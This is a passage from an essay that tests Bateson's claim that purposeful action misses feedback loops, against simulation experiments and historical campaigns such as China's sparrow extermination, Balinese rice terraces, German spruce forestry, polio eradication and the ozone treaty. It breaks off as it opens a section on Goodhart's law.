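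Both simulations support the fifth premise, that people who act on a partial picture upset what it leaves out. They are weaker evidence about why the picture was partial. Nobody could have traced the links among 2,000 variables in the time available. According to Buchner, a psychologist who reviewed this line of research, even the more modest simulations have typically had between 10 and 60 interconnected variables. People may miss a loop because they have too much to follow. Dörner also gave the rulers of Tanaland a broad goal, to promote the well-being of the whole region, which is close to what Bateson would have wanted.

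### The beer game

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied a much simpler system, a board game developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to teach management. Its four players form a supply chain of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the customer or player below and orders more from the player above (the factory brews its own). The beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed but not delivered costs a dollar. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

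Sterman collected 48 games and kept the eleven with reliable records, which left 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. On average, a team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule using the same information. Stocks and orders rose and fell in cycles of about 21 weeks. Customer demand had risen by four cases a week, but the factories' orders rose by an average of 28, from 4 to a peak of 32. The discarded games tended to be slightly worse, so these figures may understate how poorly the teams did.

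A short formula reproduced most players' orders well:

*order* = *expected demand* + *a* × (*target* − *stock* − *b* × *beer on order*)

Here *a* is the share of a shortage that the player tries to make up each week, and *b* is the share of the beer already on its way that he takes into account. Both should be 1. The average *b* was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of the beer they were waiting for. Sterman compares this to a diner who is still hungry after ordering, so he orders another meal every time the waiter passes.

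One factory player had an *a* of 0.65 and a *b* of zero. If such a player is 30 cases short, he orders about 20 cases a week for three weeks before any of them arrive, nearly 60 in total. This player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and he later had 69 cases in stock that he could not sell. A factory player on another team received orders from his distributor that also climbed to 50 a week. He counted all the beer on its way and made up only about a third of any shortage each week, and his orders varied less than the distributor's.

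After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings, and some did not believe the true figures when they saw them. This closely matches what Bateson predicted with Adam and his vengeful God. The mistake is more reasonable than it looks, since a factory player never sees a customer and the orders he receives do swing wildly, mostly because of other players' decisions.

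Players had no such excuse in Sterman (1989), *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, where one person ordered capital equipment for an entire simulated economy. The players had full information and as much time as they liked. They still produced large cycles in response to a disturbance that did not itself cycle, and a similar formula accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in their orders. They underestimated the delays and paid too little attention to the effect of their own decisions on the economy. Together, the two experiments are good evidence for the fourth premise, because most players failed to account for a return link that mattered a great deal to their goal.

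### One person in sole control

Economists can explain overfishing and overgrazing without assuming that people miss the feedback. When many boats share a fishery, each owner keeps all the profit from an extra catch but bears only a small part of the damage to the stock, so owners may fully understand the loop and still overfish. Erling Moxnes, a Norwegian researcher, gave each participant sole control of a simulated resource to see whether people would overuse it even without rivals.

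*Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* describes Moxnes's fishery experiment. He recruited 83 people, mostly from the Norwegian fisheries sector, and each managed an untouched fish stock alone. On average they built up 60 per cent more fishing capacity than they needed and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. Since nobody else could take the fish, competition cannot explain the result.

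In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes asked 48 people to set reindeer quotas over twelve years for West Finnmark, a county in northern Norway that was already overgrazed. Reindeer there live mainly on lichen in winter, and lichen recovers slowly from heavy grazing. The participants' aim was to earn as much as possible in the long run. On average they earned 29 per cent of what the best policy would have produced, and half of them earned less than 10 per cent. All of them allowed too much grazing. The best participant came within 7 per cent of the maximum, so it was possible to do well.

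Moxnes's *Are advice adhered to?* uses a later and simpler version to show how the mistake works. A sole owner inherits a pasture with lichen 24.4 millimetres thick and a herd of 1,850 animals. Each animal eats 0.004 millimetres of lichen a year, so the herd eats 7.4 millimetres. The lichen grows fastest when it is 30 millimetres thick, adding 5 millimetres a year, which is enough for 1,250 animals. Thinner lichen grows more slowly, so each year of overgrazing makes the next year's shortage worse.

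With a constant herd, the loss of lichen accelerates, but many participants apparently assumed the layer would stay constant too. If growth follows a parabola that peaks at a thickness of 30 millimetres and falls to zero at 0 and 60, a herd of 1,800 reduces the lichen by 2.4 millimetres in the first year and 3.2 in the fourth, and eats the last of it in the seventh. The best policy is to remove all the animals for a year, bring back 1,056 in the second year and keep 1,250 from the third. A group of 33 students who received no advice kept an average of 1,701 animals in the first year. After ten years their lichen averaged 12 millimetres thick.

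These studies support the fourth and fifth premises, using goals as definite as any Bateson had in mind. They do not show that circular causes are the whole difficulty, because the participants also misjudged accumulation, which is simpler than feedback. A bath fills whenever more water runs in than drains out, even if the water level has no effect on the tap. Someone who expects the level to rise and fall with the flow from the tap will be wrong about the bath, and the same mistake will make them wrong about the lichen. Since a pasture involves both accumulation and feedback, the experiments cannot show how much of the loss came from each.

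People also make the opposite mistake of fishing too little. In *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, another fishery experiment, 17 per cent of participants took hardly any fish, possibly because they thought that more fish in the water always means faster growth. That is also a failure to understand the loop, but it leads to a smaller catch than the fishery could support, not to a ruined fishery. Of all participants, about 34 per cent seemed to aim for a steady stock or a steady catch, and 45 per cent alternated between heavy fishing and recovery.

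### Practice, advice and teaching

If the blind spot were inherent in consciousness, practice and teaching should do little to remove it. The evidence is mixed. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), Sterman and Mark Paich had people repeatedly manage a new product in a simulated market. Their average results improved, but they did worse the more feedback the market contained, and experience did not reduce this handicap. They had learned to respond to certain cues without learning how the market worked. Later researchers had people play the beer game repeatedly and found clear improvement. When those players thought aloud, their comments suggested they were making better use of the important information and planning further ahead.

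Competition and prices also help somewhat. In the experiments reported in *Do Markets Mitigate Misperceptions of Feedback?*, participants did better when they traded in a market but still fell well short of the best possible result. The more complex the task, the more they ignored, including how others in the market would respond.

The kind of information people receive makes a large difference to how well they do. In the quota experiment, Moxnes gave half the participants exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each level. Their average income was 509 million kroner, compared with 175 million for those without the figures, though even the better-informed group earned only 43 per cent of the maximum possible. A description of how the lichen system works had no significant effect, so explaining the loop to people did not show them how to manage it. The figures helped even though the participants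 who received them seem to have understood the system little better. In a later study with the simpler pasture, participants who could explore the growth of the lichen in an interactive program beforehand made smaller mistakes from the start.

In the same pasture task, Moxnes gave 134 people conflicting advice from two experts. One expert recommended keeping the herd at 1,800. The other recommended the right policy, which was to remove all the animals for a year. Some participants read this advice from an "activist" who accused the previous owner of greed and said almost nothing about feedback, while others read it from a "systems analyst" who correctly explained that grazing had exceeded growth. Both groups did better than people without advice, but the activist's readers did best, keeping an average of 1,240 animals in the first year compared with 1,450 for the analyst's readers.

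Some of the students had spent 9 to 15 hours learning about stocks, flows and simple feedback before they took part. Among students who read the analyst's advice, those with this teaching kept an average of 1,294 animals in the first year and those without it kept 1,582, although this difference could fairly easily be due to chance. Among those who read the activist's advice, the teaching made no difference. Moxnes did not test taught students without any advice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of what they had learned from their ability to follow the analyst's advice.

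People can learn to manage loops, and some manage them well from the start. These results do not fit the idea that consciousness is permanently blind to loops. But a few hours of teaching or a good explanation does not make most people competent, even in a system as simple as one herd on one pasture.

### Is the rest of the mind any wiser?

Bateson hoped that less conscious parts of the mind might correct the narrowness of conscious purpose, but he did not think those parts were wise on their own. Speaking about psychedelic drugs in London, he said that letting unconscious material gush out merely exchanges one partial view of the self for another.

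Some experiments do suggest that people can control a loop they cannot describe. Buchner discusses the work of Donald Broadbent, Dianne Berry and their colleagues, who compared how well people control a system with what they can say about it. In their best-known task, participants run a simulated sugar factory and try to keep its output at a target. Apart from a small random element, each month's output is twice the workforce minus the previous month's output, in suitable units. Common sense is a poor guide here. If the target is 9 and the output is now 6, a manager who sets the workforce at 9 and leaves it there gets 12, then 6, then 12 again. With practice, people got better at hitting the target but no better at answering questions about how the factory worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers without improving their control.

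This gives Bateson some support, but this kind of skill is not wisdom in his sense, which means knowing the larger system and being guided by it. A player may only remember what worked the last time the output was 6. The beer game is also evidence against trusting intuition. Sterman did not think his players used a formula to work out their orders. They reacted to an empty shelf by ordering more, and this quick, half-automatic response caused most of the trouble. A player who stopped to consciously add up the beer already on its way would have done much better.

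Guddemi looks for support in brain science, drawing on Iain McGilchrist's *The Master and His Emissary* (2009), which associates the left hemisphere of the brain with narrow attention for getting food and the right with a broad watch on the surroundings. Bateson made a similar contrast in some late, informal talks, but not in the 1968 paper. The hemispheres do differ. In most people, the left does more to produce speech. But in a healthy brain they constantly exchange information, and both contribute to almost any complicated task. Guddemi says that McGilchrist uses the hemispheres partly as symbols, and that McGilchrist's book moves into "historical speculation". A difference in breadth of attention also does not show that either hemisphere is better at noticing circular causation. The experiments on feedback tested whole people, so their results do not depend on which hemisphere did what.

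Guddemi also cites the psychologist Bernard Baars, who compares conscious attention to a spotlight in a theatre. The image fits Bateson's argument because a spotlight leaves most of the stage dark. But Baars also says that consciousness helps people detect errors, edit plans and learn, all of which involve comparing a result with an intention and changing course. If Baars is right, consciousness helps people correct their mistakes, even though it also contributes to them.

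### More power over the environment

The problem is urgent because people can do serious damage. Bateson admitted that humans had been conscious and purposeful for at least a million years, but he was worried about the addition of modern technology. The paper gives two reasons why the problem had grown, apart from the rise of companies and similar organizations.

One is the habit of altering the environment. An animal that is too cold can change itself, for example by growing thicker fur. It can also move, or change a small part of its surroundings, as a bird does by building a nest. Bateson thought most steps in evolution were changes within the organism. He argued that species that control their environment tend to create ecosystems that support only themselves and the few organisms that live with or on them. People have created such ecosystems for themselves, in cities, and then for the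 species they keep, in cornfields and battery hen farms. A field of one crop has fewer predators and alternative prey than an oak wood, so fewer loops hold a pest in check.

The other reason is that people have more power than before. Bateson wrote that they could now wreck themselves and their environment "with the very best of conscious intentions". More power can cause this harm even if people understand the world as well as they used to, just as a governor that corrects too strongly makes an engine's errors grow. A government that sprays a pest from aircraft instead of by hand may turn a tolerable mistake into a serious one.

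Guddemi adds that power weakens the signals that might correct it. People who live off one valley have to notice when its soil fails because they will go hungry, while people who buy food from a dozen countries barely notice the loss. He suggests that some traditional societies may have lived within their limits because they were too weak to do otherwise, and he acknowledges that others damaged their surroundings badly. On this account, technology both enlarges the effects of a skewed picture and makes the picture worse.

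Bateson's "power ratio" between conscious purpose and the environment leaves out the measuring instruments that technology provides. Nobody can feel carbon dioxide rising in the atmosphere, but a laboratory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii had been measuring it since 1958, ten years before he wrote the paper. Satellites, medical tests and fish counts have made other slow changes visible. Whether technology has on balance made people more dangerous to the systems they live in depends on how quickly they act on such measurements, compared with how quickly they can dig, spray and build. Laboratory experiments cannot answer that, but most participants in the reindeer studies reduced their herds too slowly even though they received free, accurate measurements of the lichen's thickness every year.

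## Campaigns that upset a system, and campaigns that worked

In his London lecture, Bateson imagined someone killing off the thrushes in a wood. China had tried something similar nine years earlier, when its government set out to exterminate the country's sparrows. Such campaigns test his argument at full scale, with the power of a state behind a single goal. They are harder to interpret than laboratory games because each happens only once, and many other things happen at the same time.

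### Sparrows in China

In 1955 farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating their grain. He added the birds to a list of four pests, alongside flies, mosquitoes and rats, that the country was to eliminate within seven years. The mass killing began in 1958. Millions of people smashed nests and eggs, fired slingshots, and beat pots and pans to keep sparrows in the air until the birds dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

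Adult sparrows eat grain, but in spring and summer insects can make up 70 to 80 per cent of their chicks' diet. Killing a sparrow therefore saves some grain but also spares the locusts and planthoppers it would have fed to its chicks. In *Campaigning for Extinction*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much damage those insects did.

Nobody had counted China's sparrows in the 1950s, so the researchers used modern birdwatchers' records and climate and soil data to estimate how well each county suits the birds. They then tracked rice and wheat harvests in 610 rural counties from 1954 to 1965. If sparrows had been protecting the crops, the counties that suited them best should have suffered most from their loss. Before 1958, harvests in those counties showed no sign of falling behind. Between 1958 and 1961, rice output fell a further 5.3 per cent and wheat output a further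 8.7 per cent for each standard deviation of suitability (a typical difference between counties).

Scaled up to the whole country, these results imply that the campaign caused 19.6 per cent of the crop losses during the famine of 1959 to 1961, and 1.95 million deaths. Estimates of the famine's total death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million. The estimate of deaths caused by the campaign is much less certain than the one for crop losses. When the researchers pool the years 1958 to 1961 and use the full suitability score, they cannot distinguish the extra deaths from zero. They find a clear effect when they look at 1960 alone, or compare the more suitable half of the counties with the less suitable half.

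The loss of the sparrows was only part of the cause of those deaths. The state took a share of each county's grain, and during the campaign it demanded more from the counties that suited sparrows, probably because officials expected harvests there to improve. Deaths peaked in 1960, when those demands were heaviest relative to the harvest. Frank and colleagues think it unlikely that losing the sparrows would have done so much harm without the extra grain demands.

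The main rival explanation is the Great Leap Forward, which began at about the same time. It forced farmers into communes, moved labour into steelmaking, and led peasants to slaughter their draft animals. Provinces that reported killing more sparrows also had more people eating in communal canteens, which suggests that zealous officials may have pursued every policy harder. Frank and colleagues attribute that correlation to three unusual provinces, and their main results are based on where sparrows could live rather than on reported kills. The harvest results also hold when they allow for regional differences in several of the other policies. A more serious problem is that nobody recorded pest outbreaks systematically, so the study links sparrow habitat to lost grain without measuring the insects in between. Their simulation of predators and prey does not fill this gap, because it produces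 increases in crop damage anywhere up to 40 per cent and would have fitted many different results.

The case supports Bateson's claim about what happens when people break a loop, but it fits less well with his account of why they break it. VoxDev, an outlet that summarizes research on economic development, blames a failure to anticipate second-order effects. The biologist Zhu Xi, however, had anticipated them. Before the campaign, he warned Mao that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of sparrows in Prussia in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects, and had to import new birds. Mao went ahead anyway. In 1960 a vice-premier was still claiming that harvests had grown steadily. Local officials were inflating their figures at the time to meet national targets, so the leadership's own reporting system hid the results.

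Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list in March 1960, after further protests from scientists. China then reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, although Frank and colleagues could not find formal confirmation. Rice and wheat harvests in the affected counties had returned to normal by about 1965.

### Rice terraces in Bali

The Indonesian government also wanted more grain. It required farmers in Bali to plant new high-yield rice continuously, according to a teaching case from SESYNC, an American environmental research centre. Until then, networks of water temples had coordinated when the local irrigation associations, called *subaks*, planted their fields and when they left them fallow.

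The schedule balanced two dangers, pests and water shortage. If neighbouring farmers harvest together and leave a large area fallow, the pests lose their food and their numbers collapse. But if too many farmers plant together, they all need water in the same weeks and the rivers cannot supply it. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the economist John Miller reduced the problem to a game between two farmers on one stream. If the farmers plant on the same date, the upstream farmer gets a full crop, worth 1, and the downstream farmer loses a share *w* to water shortage and gets 1 − *w*. If they plant on different dates, pests move between the fields, and each farmer loses a share *p* to them and gets 1 − *p*.

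The upstream farmer always does better when both plant together. The downstream farmer does better only if the loss to pests, *p*, is greater than the loss to water shortage, *w*. With *p* at 0.5 and *w* at 0.3, planting together gives them 1 and 0.7, while planting apart gives each of them 0.5. Pests also give the upstream farmer a reason to share water, because the downstream farmer will choose another date once *w* rises above *p*. When farmers are ordered to plant as often as possible, regardless of these incentives, they tend to end up planting apart, with 1 − *p* each.

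Real pests can do as much damage as the ones in this example. In field data, losses were around 1 per cent where farmers synchronized their harvests and more than 50 per cent under continual cropping. These figures come from different places and seasons, so the schedule may not explain the whole gap. The new rice varieties and the pesticides that came with them may also have contributed, since farmers elsewhere in Indonesia who had never had water temples suffered planthopper outbreaks too.

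Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer tried to isolate the effect of the schedule in a computer model, which they published in 1993. It covered 172 *subaks* along two rivers and calculated rainfall, river flow, rice growth and the spread of pests. They ran the model with different degrees of coordination, from every *subak* choosing its own dates to all of them planting at once. Harvests were best between these extremes, when the *subaks* coordinated in groups about the size of those the temples organized. In a second test, each *subak* began with a random schedule and copied any neighbour that had a better harvest. Within a few simulated years, the *subaks* formed similar groups. The Santa Fe Institute, where Lansing is an external professor, presents this as an explanation of how the temple networks could have arisen without anyone designing them.

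Lansing (2017) later proposed a game in which farmers' local choices lead to nearly the largest possible total harvest. It predicts a statistical pattern in the sizes of the patches that farmers plant together, and images of real terraces show that pattern. The match gives the model some support, but other processes can produce the same kind of pattern. Changes to the 1993 model have also shown that whether the *subaks* find a good schedule depends heavily on how the pests behave and how farmers are assumed to make decisions. Some anthropologists doubt that the temples ran irrigation as independently as Lansing believes. Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin, for example, argued in 2003 that Balinese kings and lords had a large part in it.

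These doubts concern who coordinated the planting and how the arrangement began, and matter less to what happened when it stopped. The National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets* recounts that officials were told here too, by Lansing, who tried to persuade them that the temple rituals also managed the ecology. It says they did not change course until the computer model favoured the temples. The foundation paid for Lansing's research, so it had an interest in reporting a success. Still, a planner could easily miss the loop, because the people who kept it going described their work as religion.

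### German forestry

In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began replacing old mixed woods with rows of trees of a single species and age, often Norway spruce, to get a steady and predictable supply of timber. They also cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood. The political scientist James C. Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with their story. The first generation of trees grew very well, and foresters in other countries copied the method.

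Scott bases his account of what happened next on the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote in 1968 that the damage took about a century to show clearly. Plochmann reported that after two or three generations of pure spruce, land often dropped one or two "site classes" (grades based on how tall trees grow by a given age). He put the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent. He had in mind a loop through the soil, in which trees drop leaves and branches, soil organisms break them down, and the nutrients feed the next trees. Spruce needles rot slowly and make the soil more acid, so more of the nutrients stay locked in the litter. On this account, the first generation did well because it was using up soil that the old forest had made.

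Plochmann's figure compares successive generations on the same land, with no mixed wood beside them as a control. Other things also changed between the generations. Villagers raked up litter for animal bedding, which took nutrients out of the forest, and industry polluted the air. The British forester Julian Evans reviewed the evidence in 1999 and traced much of the alarm to a survey of Saxony from 1923, in which about 8 per cent of the stands had dropped two classes. He concluded that the foresters had mostly planted spruce on land that did not suit it. A Danish comparison in 1961 found no great difference between first and second generations.

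Spruce has since grown faster. In 2014 Hans Pretzsch and colleagues reported that stands of spruce and beech on long-term plots in central Europe were adding 10 to 30 per cent more volume a year than in 1960. They attributed the increase mainly to warmer weather, longer growing seasons and nitrogen from the air, any of which could hide some loss of fertility. Scott's general claim that yields fell by a fifth or more is therefore doubtful, though it may well be right for particular places.

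The evidence that the plantations were fragile is better. Between January 2018 and April 2021, a period of drought, storms and bark beetles, Germany lost tree cover on about 501,000 hectares, almost 5 per cent of its forest, according to satellite measurements by the German Aerospace Center. Spruce suffered most. The beetle that did most of the damage breeds in spruce, so it finds new hosts more easily in a spruce plantation than in a mixed wood. The drought was exceptional and killed trees in mixed woods as well. But foresters had known for well over a century that storms and insects do more damage to pure spruce, and many kept planting it because it made money.

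### Polio and the "bag of tricks"

Bateson used medicine as an example of how purpose shapes what people know. In his account, doctors decide that it would be nice to get rid of polio, so they study polio. Jonas Salk finds a vaccine, the funding moves on to cancer, and medicine ends up as a "bag of tricks". Bateson admitted that some of the tricks were "very valuable", but he complained that medicine included very little knowledge of the body as a self-correcting whole. He remarked that the physiologist Walter Cannon had written *The Wisdom of the Body* but that nobody had written a book on the wisdom of medical science. The remark was unfair to medical science, since Cannon had done his work on self-correction at Harvard Medical School.

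The evidence that Salk's trick worked is better than the evidence for anything else discussed here. In part of the 1954 trial, researchers randomly assigned about 400,000 children to receive the vaccine or an injection of salt water. Polio paralysed 33 of the vaccinated children and 115 of the others. Because the assignment was random, differences in income, hygiene or local outbreaks cannot explain the gap.

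Vaccination also works on a loop, in which each infected child infects others. If a child with polio would infect six others in a population without immunity, he will infect only one when five in every six children are immune. With more immunity than that, the outbreak shrinks. In the early 1990s, according to Outbreak News Today's *Afghanistan reports 4 more wild poliovirus* (2026), Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 cases a year and Afghanistan about 2,000. By 2021 there were six cases of wild polio worldwide. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 20 million people who can walk today would otherwise be paralysed, though this depends on assumptions about how polio would have spread without the vaccine.

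Bateson could have drawn a stronger example from polio than he did. Large polio epidemics began only in the late nineteenth century, in countries that were becoming cleaner. The usual explanation is that most babies had previously caught the virus while antibodies from their mothers still protected them. Better sanitation delayed infection until that protection had gone, so more children were paralysed. If this is right, sanitation had disturbed a loop that nobody knew existed, and the vaccine remedied the side effect. Even so, hardly anyone would conclude that cities should not have improved their sanitation.

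The vaccine used in most of the polio eradication campaign can itself lead to paralysis. Salk's vaccine contains killed virus, but this one, developed by Albert Sabin, is given as drops of weakened live virus, which can pass from child to child. Where many children lack immunity, the weakened virus may circulate long enough to mutate and cause paralysis again. Akst's *Polio Vaccination Causes More Infections than Wild Virus* reported that by November 2019 these vaccine-derived viruses had paralysed 157 people that year, more than the wild virus had.

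A decision in 2016 made this much worse. One of the wild virus's three types, type 2, had disappeared, so health authorities removed it from the oral vaccine to keep the vaccine from starting type 2 outbreaks. But some vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating, and each year more children were born without immunity to it. Cases rose to 366 in 2019 and 1,078 in 2020. A review that the eradication programme itself commissioned called the change "an unqualified failure". The planners had considered this danger, but they overestimated how quickly they could stop the remaining outbreaks.

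Cases have fallen since, partly because of a new oral vaccine that is less likely to mutate. A July 2026 issue of the weekly *Polio Global update* lists 448 type 2 cases in 2024, 227 in 2025, and 65 so far in 2026. Health Policy Watch's *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* reports that these outbreaks persist where few children get the vaccine, so the remedy is more vaccination.

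Wild polio is increasing again. There were 99 cases in 2024 and 52 in 2025, according to an August issue of *Polio Global update* (2026). VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) gives 48 cases for 2026 by late October, 42 in Afghanistan and six in Pakistan. Pakistan's count had reached 11 by 1 December, according to IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026), which brought the year's total to at least 53.

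VOA links the rise in polio cases in Afghanistan to the Taliban's ban on house-to-house vaccination in September 2024. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan health authorities instead blame the return of refugees from Pakistan. Both explanations could be true, since an infected traveller starts an outbreak only where there are children without immunity. In Pakistan, gunmen kidnapped several polio workers and killed police guarding them in the autumn of 2026. Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’* describes a widespread belief that eradication is something the West wants. The CIA had given people a reason to be suspicious in 2011, when it used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in the search for Osama bin Laden. The feedback loop that now holds the campaign back is therefore between vaccinators and the families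 they want to reach, and laboratory work cannot fix it.

### The ozone layer

In the 1930s, manufacturers began replacing the poisonous or flammable gases in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither. Later they also used CFCs in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would release chlorine that would destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third.

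The ozone level corrects itself because sunlight constantly makes ozone and natural reactions destroy it. As a much simplified example, suppose sunlight makes 100 units a day and 10 per cent of the ozone breaks down each day. The level settles at 1,000 units, where the gain equals the loss. If chlorine from CFCs raises the daily loss to 15 per cent, the level settles at about 667. Once the chlorine has gone, the level climbs back to 1,000. CFCs had disturbed the balance without breaking the process that maintains it, so governments only had to stop the release of CFCs for the ozone to recover.

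In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the production of CFCs in rich countries. Within five years they had tightened this to a full phase-out by 1996. The treaty's scientific panel reported in 2022 that countries had eliminated nearly 99 per cent of the substances the treaty covered. The panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

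In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues estimated what the treaty achieved by simulating a world without it, which lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065. They assumed that CFC production would have kept growing by 3 per cent a year, which is probably too pessimistic, because Americans were already buying fewer spray cans in the 1970s and some governments had acted on their own. Weather also changes the size of the Antarctic hole from year to year, so a small hole in one season proves little. But instruments have measured the fall in chlorine directly, and the treaty is the only plausible explanation for it.

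The treaty also had side effects. Many of the gases that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut them. In 2018 American scientists noticed that one banned CFC was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Others traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there took action. The people who ran the treaty kept measuring the air for decades after they had got what they wanted, whereas Bateson worried that planners would stop looking at that point.

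### Hirschman's objection

Bateson told his London audience that "lack of systemic wisdom is always punished." His warning resembles arguments that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). Hirschman collected two centuries of attacks on reform and found the same few claims again and again. One is "futility", the claim that a reform will change nothing. Another is "perversity", the claim that it will produce the opposite of its intended effect. Opponents of poor relief said it would create more poor people, and opponents of the vote for working men said it would lead to tyranny. Hirschman did not deny that reforms sometimes backfire, but he objected that people make the perversity claim whatever the reform, because it lets them oppose a policy without opposing its goal.

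Hirschman also pointed out that unintended effects can be good. Compulsory schooling, for example, left many mothers free to take jobs. In his earlier work on Latin America, he used the term "fracasomania" for the habit of writing off every policy as a failure, even when it had partly succeeded. Memory encourages this habit, because people remember a famine for centuries but nobody can identify the particular child who would have caught polio in 1995. Stories of backfiring plans, like those Bateson collected, are easy to find, but they don't show how often plans backfire.

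This objection shows that acting without understanding the whole system does not always backfire. Vaccinators nearly eliminated a disease without understanding the whole body, let alone the whole society. But a narrower version of Bateson's argument survives, because it applies to some reforms and not others. Zhu Xi named a bird, an insect that the bird eats and a crop that the insect eats, rather than telling Mao that campaigns against pests backfire in general. Any of his claims could have turned out to be false, and the same reasoning gave no grounds for sparing the bedbugs. Anyone who objects to a plan this way also has to say how strong the loop is, since almost any plan disturbs something.

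Bateson's argument also predicts when each of Hirschman's two claims will come true. A plan will be futile if it overlooks a loop that still works, and perverse if it breaks one. Futility seems to be more common. In the field trials that Janssen and van Rijn gathered, spraying where pests had natural enemies made no significant difference overall. Doing nothing isn't safe either once someone has disturbed a system. In 1987, being cautious by changing as little as possible would have meant continuing to make CFCs.

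### Delay, reversal and who was watching

Five well-known cases cannot establish a rule, but they do count against some obvious ones.

| Campaign | Time until harm was clear | Time to undo it | Who was watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows | 1 to 2 years | About 5 years for harvests | Scientists, whom leaders ignored |
| Bali | A few seasons | Probably a few seasons | Farmers, whom officials ignored |
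| Spruce | About a century | Decades | Foresters, with no mixed woods for comparison |
| Oral polio vaccine | Months to years | Years, for each outbreak | Laboratories that test patients and sewage |
| CFCs | About 50 years | About 80 years | A worldwide network of instruments |

Quick feedback helps a campaign only if it reaches someone who can change the plan and wants to know. The sparrow campaign produced clear signs of trouble within two years, but Chinese officials had strong reasons to report good harvests, and it became the deadliest of the five. Slow feedback may help explain what went wrong with the spruce plantations, where the forester who planted a stand was dead before anyone could judge the second generation. But CFCs took half a century to show their effects, and governments still dealt with them well. The people who measured ozone had no such reason to report good news, and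 governments had asked them for their results.

A mistake does more harm when it is hard to reverse. Sparrows could return to the fields within a few years, and the harvests recovered with them, though people had already starved. CFCs stay in the air for decades after production stops, so waiting for certainty would have done great harm. Governments signed the treaty before scientists had fully settled the cause of the Antarctic hole. When a mistake will take a long time to undo, planners have to act on a forecast, which requires understanding the loop beforehand.

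The successes also had easier targets. Wild poliovirus infects only people and no other species depends on it, and CFCs did not exist before factories made them, so removing either one disrupted few other feedback loops. Sparrows, fallow fields and dead wood each served several functions, and the planners had considered only one. Before removing something, planners can ask what else depends on it, which is more practical than trying to understand a whole society or forest. Asking this would not have prevented every failure. The officials who withdrew the type 2 vaccine in 2016 knew what depended on it and had an excellent system for detecting outbreaks, but they still could not vaccinate children fast enough to keep up with the virus.

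## Goodhart's law: what happens to the things a measure leaves out

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. During the sparrow campaign, harvest figures were a proxy for having enough food, and Chinese officials inflated them. Once officials had to hit a number, the figures stopped reflecting how much food there was. This is an example of Goodhart's law, although the British economist Charles Goodhart was thinking about money when he stated it.

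### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new way of managing the money supply, with results that Goodhart (1984) called "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his original paper. Central banks in several countries were starting to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, because its growth had been a good guide to inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily, according to a first-person account by Goodhart that an anonymous blog reposted without a source as *Goodhart's law* (2018). By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures that central banks had picked seemed to be the worst affected. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked, as a humorous aside, that "any observed statistical regularity will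 tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

Central banks should have expected some disappointment, because the measure that looks steadiest over a few years probably owes part of its record to luck, which will not last. But luck explains only why the chosen measure became no better than the others, not why it became worse. *Goodhart's law* adds that people change their behaviour when someone sets a target, which the American economist Robert Lucas was arguing at about the same time. It also points out that the authorities may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate because they want to report success.

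The American psychologist Donald Campbell had given a similar warning in 1969. Seidman and Couzens, in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, quote him on the "politically motivated changes in record keeping" that follow when official records become public indicators. They found signs of this in Washington, where the police were under pressure to reduce crime. Officers began to record a larger share of thefts as worth less than 50 dollars, which kept those thefts out of the index of serious crime.

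Campbell (1976) gave the fuller statement of what people now call Campbell's law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a version of which he had presented in Hungary in 1974. He wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor.

The popular wording is more recent. In a 1997 discussion of audits of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin.

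The three statements make different claims. Goodhart's describes a tendency in statistical relationships. Strathern's has no qualifications, so a single measure that stayed reliable after becoming a target would refute it as worded. Campbell's is a matter of degree, and only Campbell's includes the claim that the thing people care about gets worse. For example, pupils may learn less if teachers spend the year drilling them for the test. If teachers simply raise everyone's marks instead, the marks become useless but the pupils learn as much as before.

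### Four ways a proxy can fail

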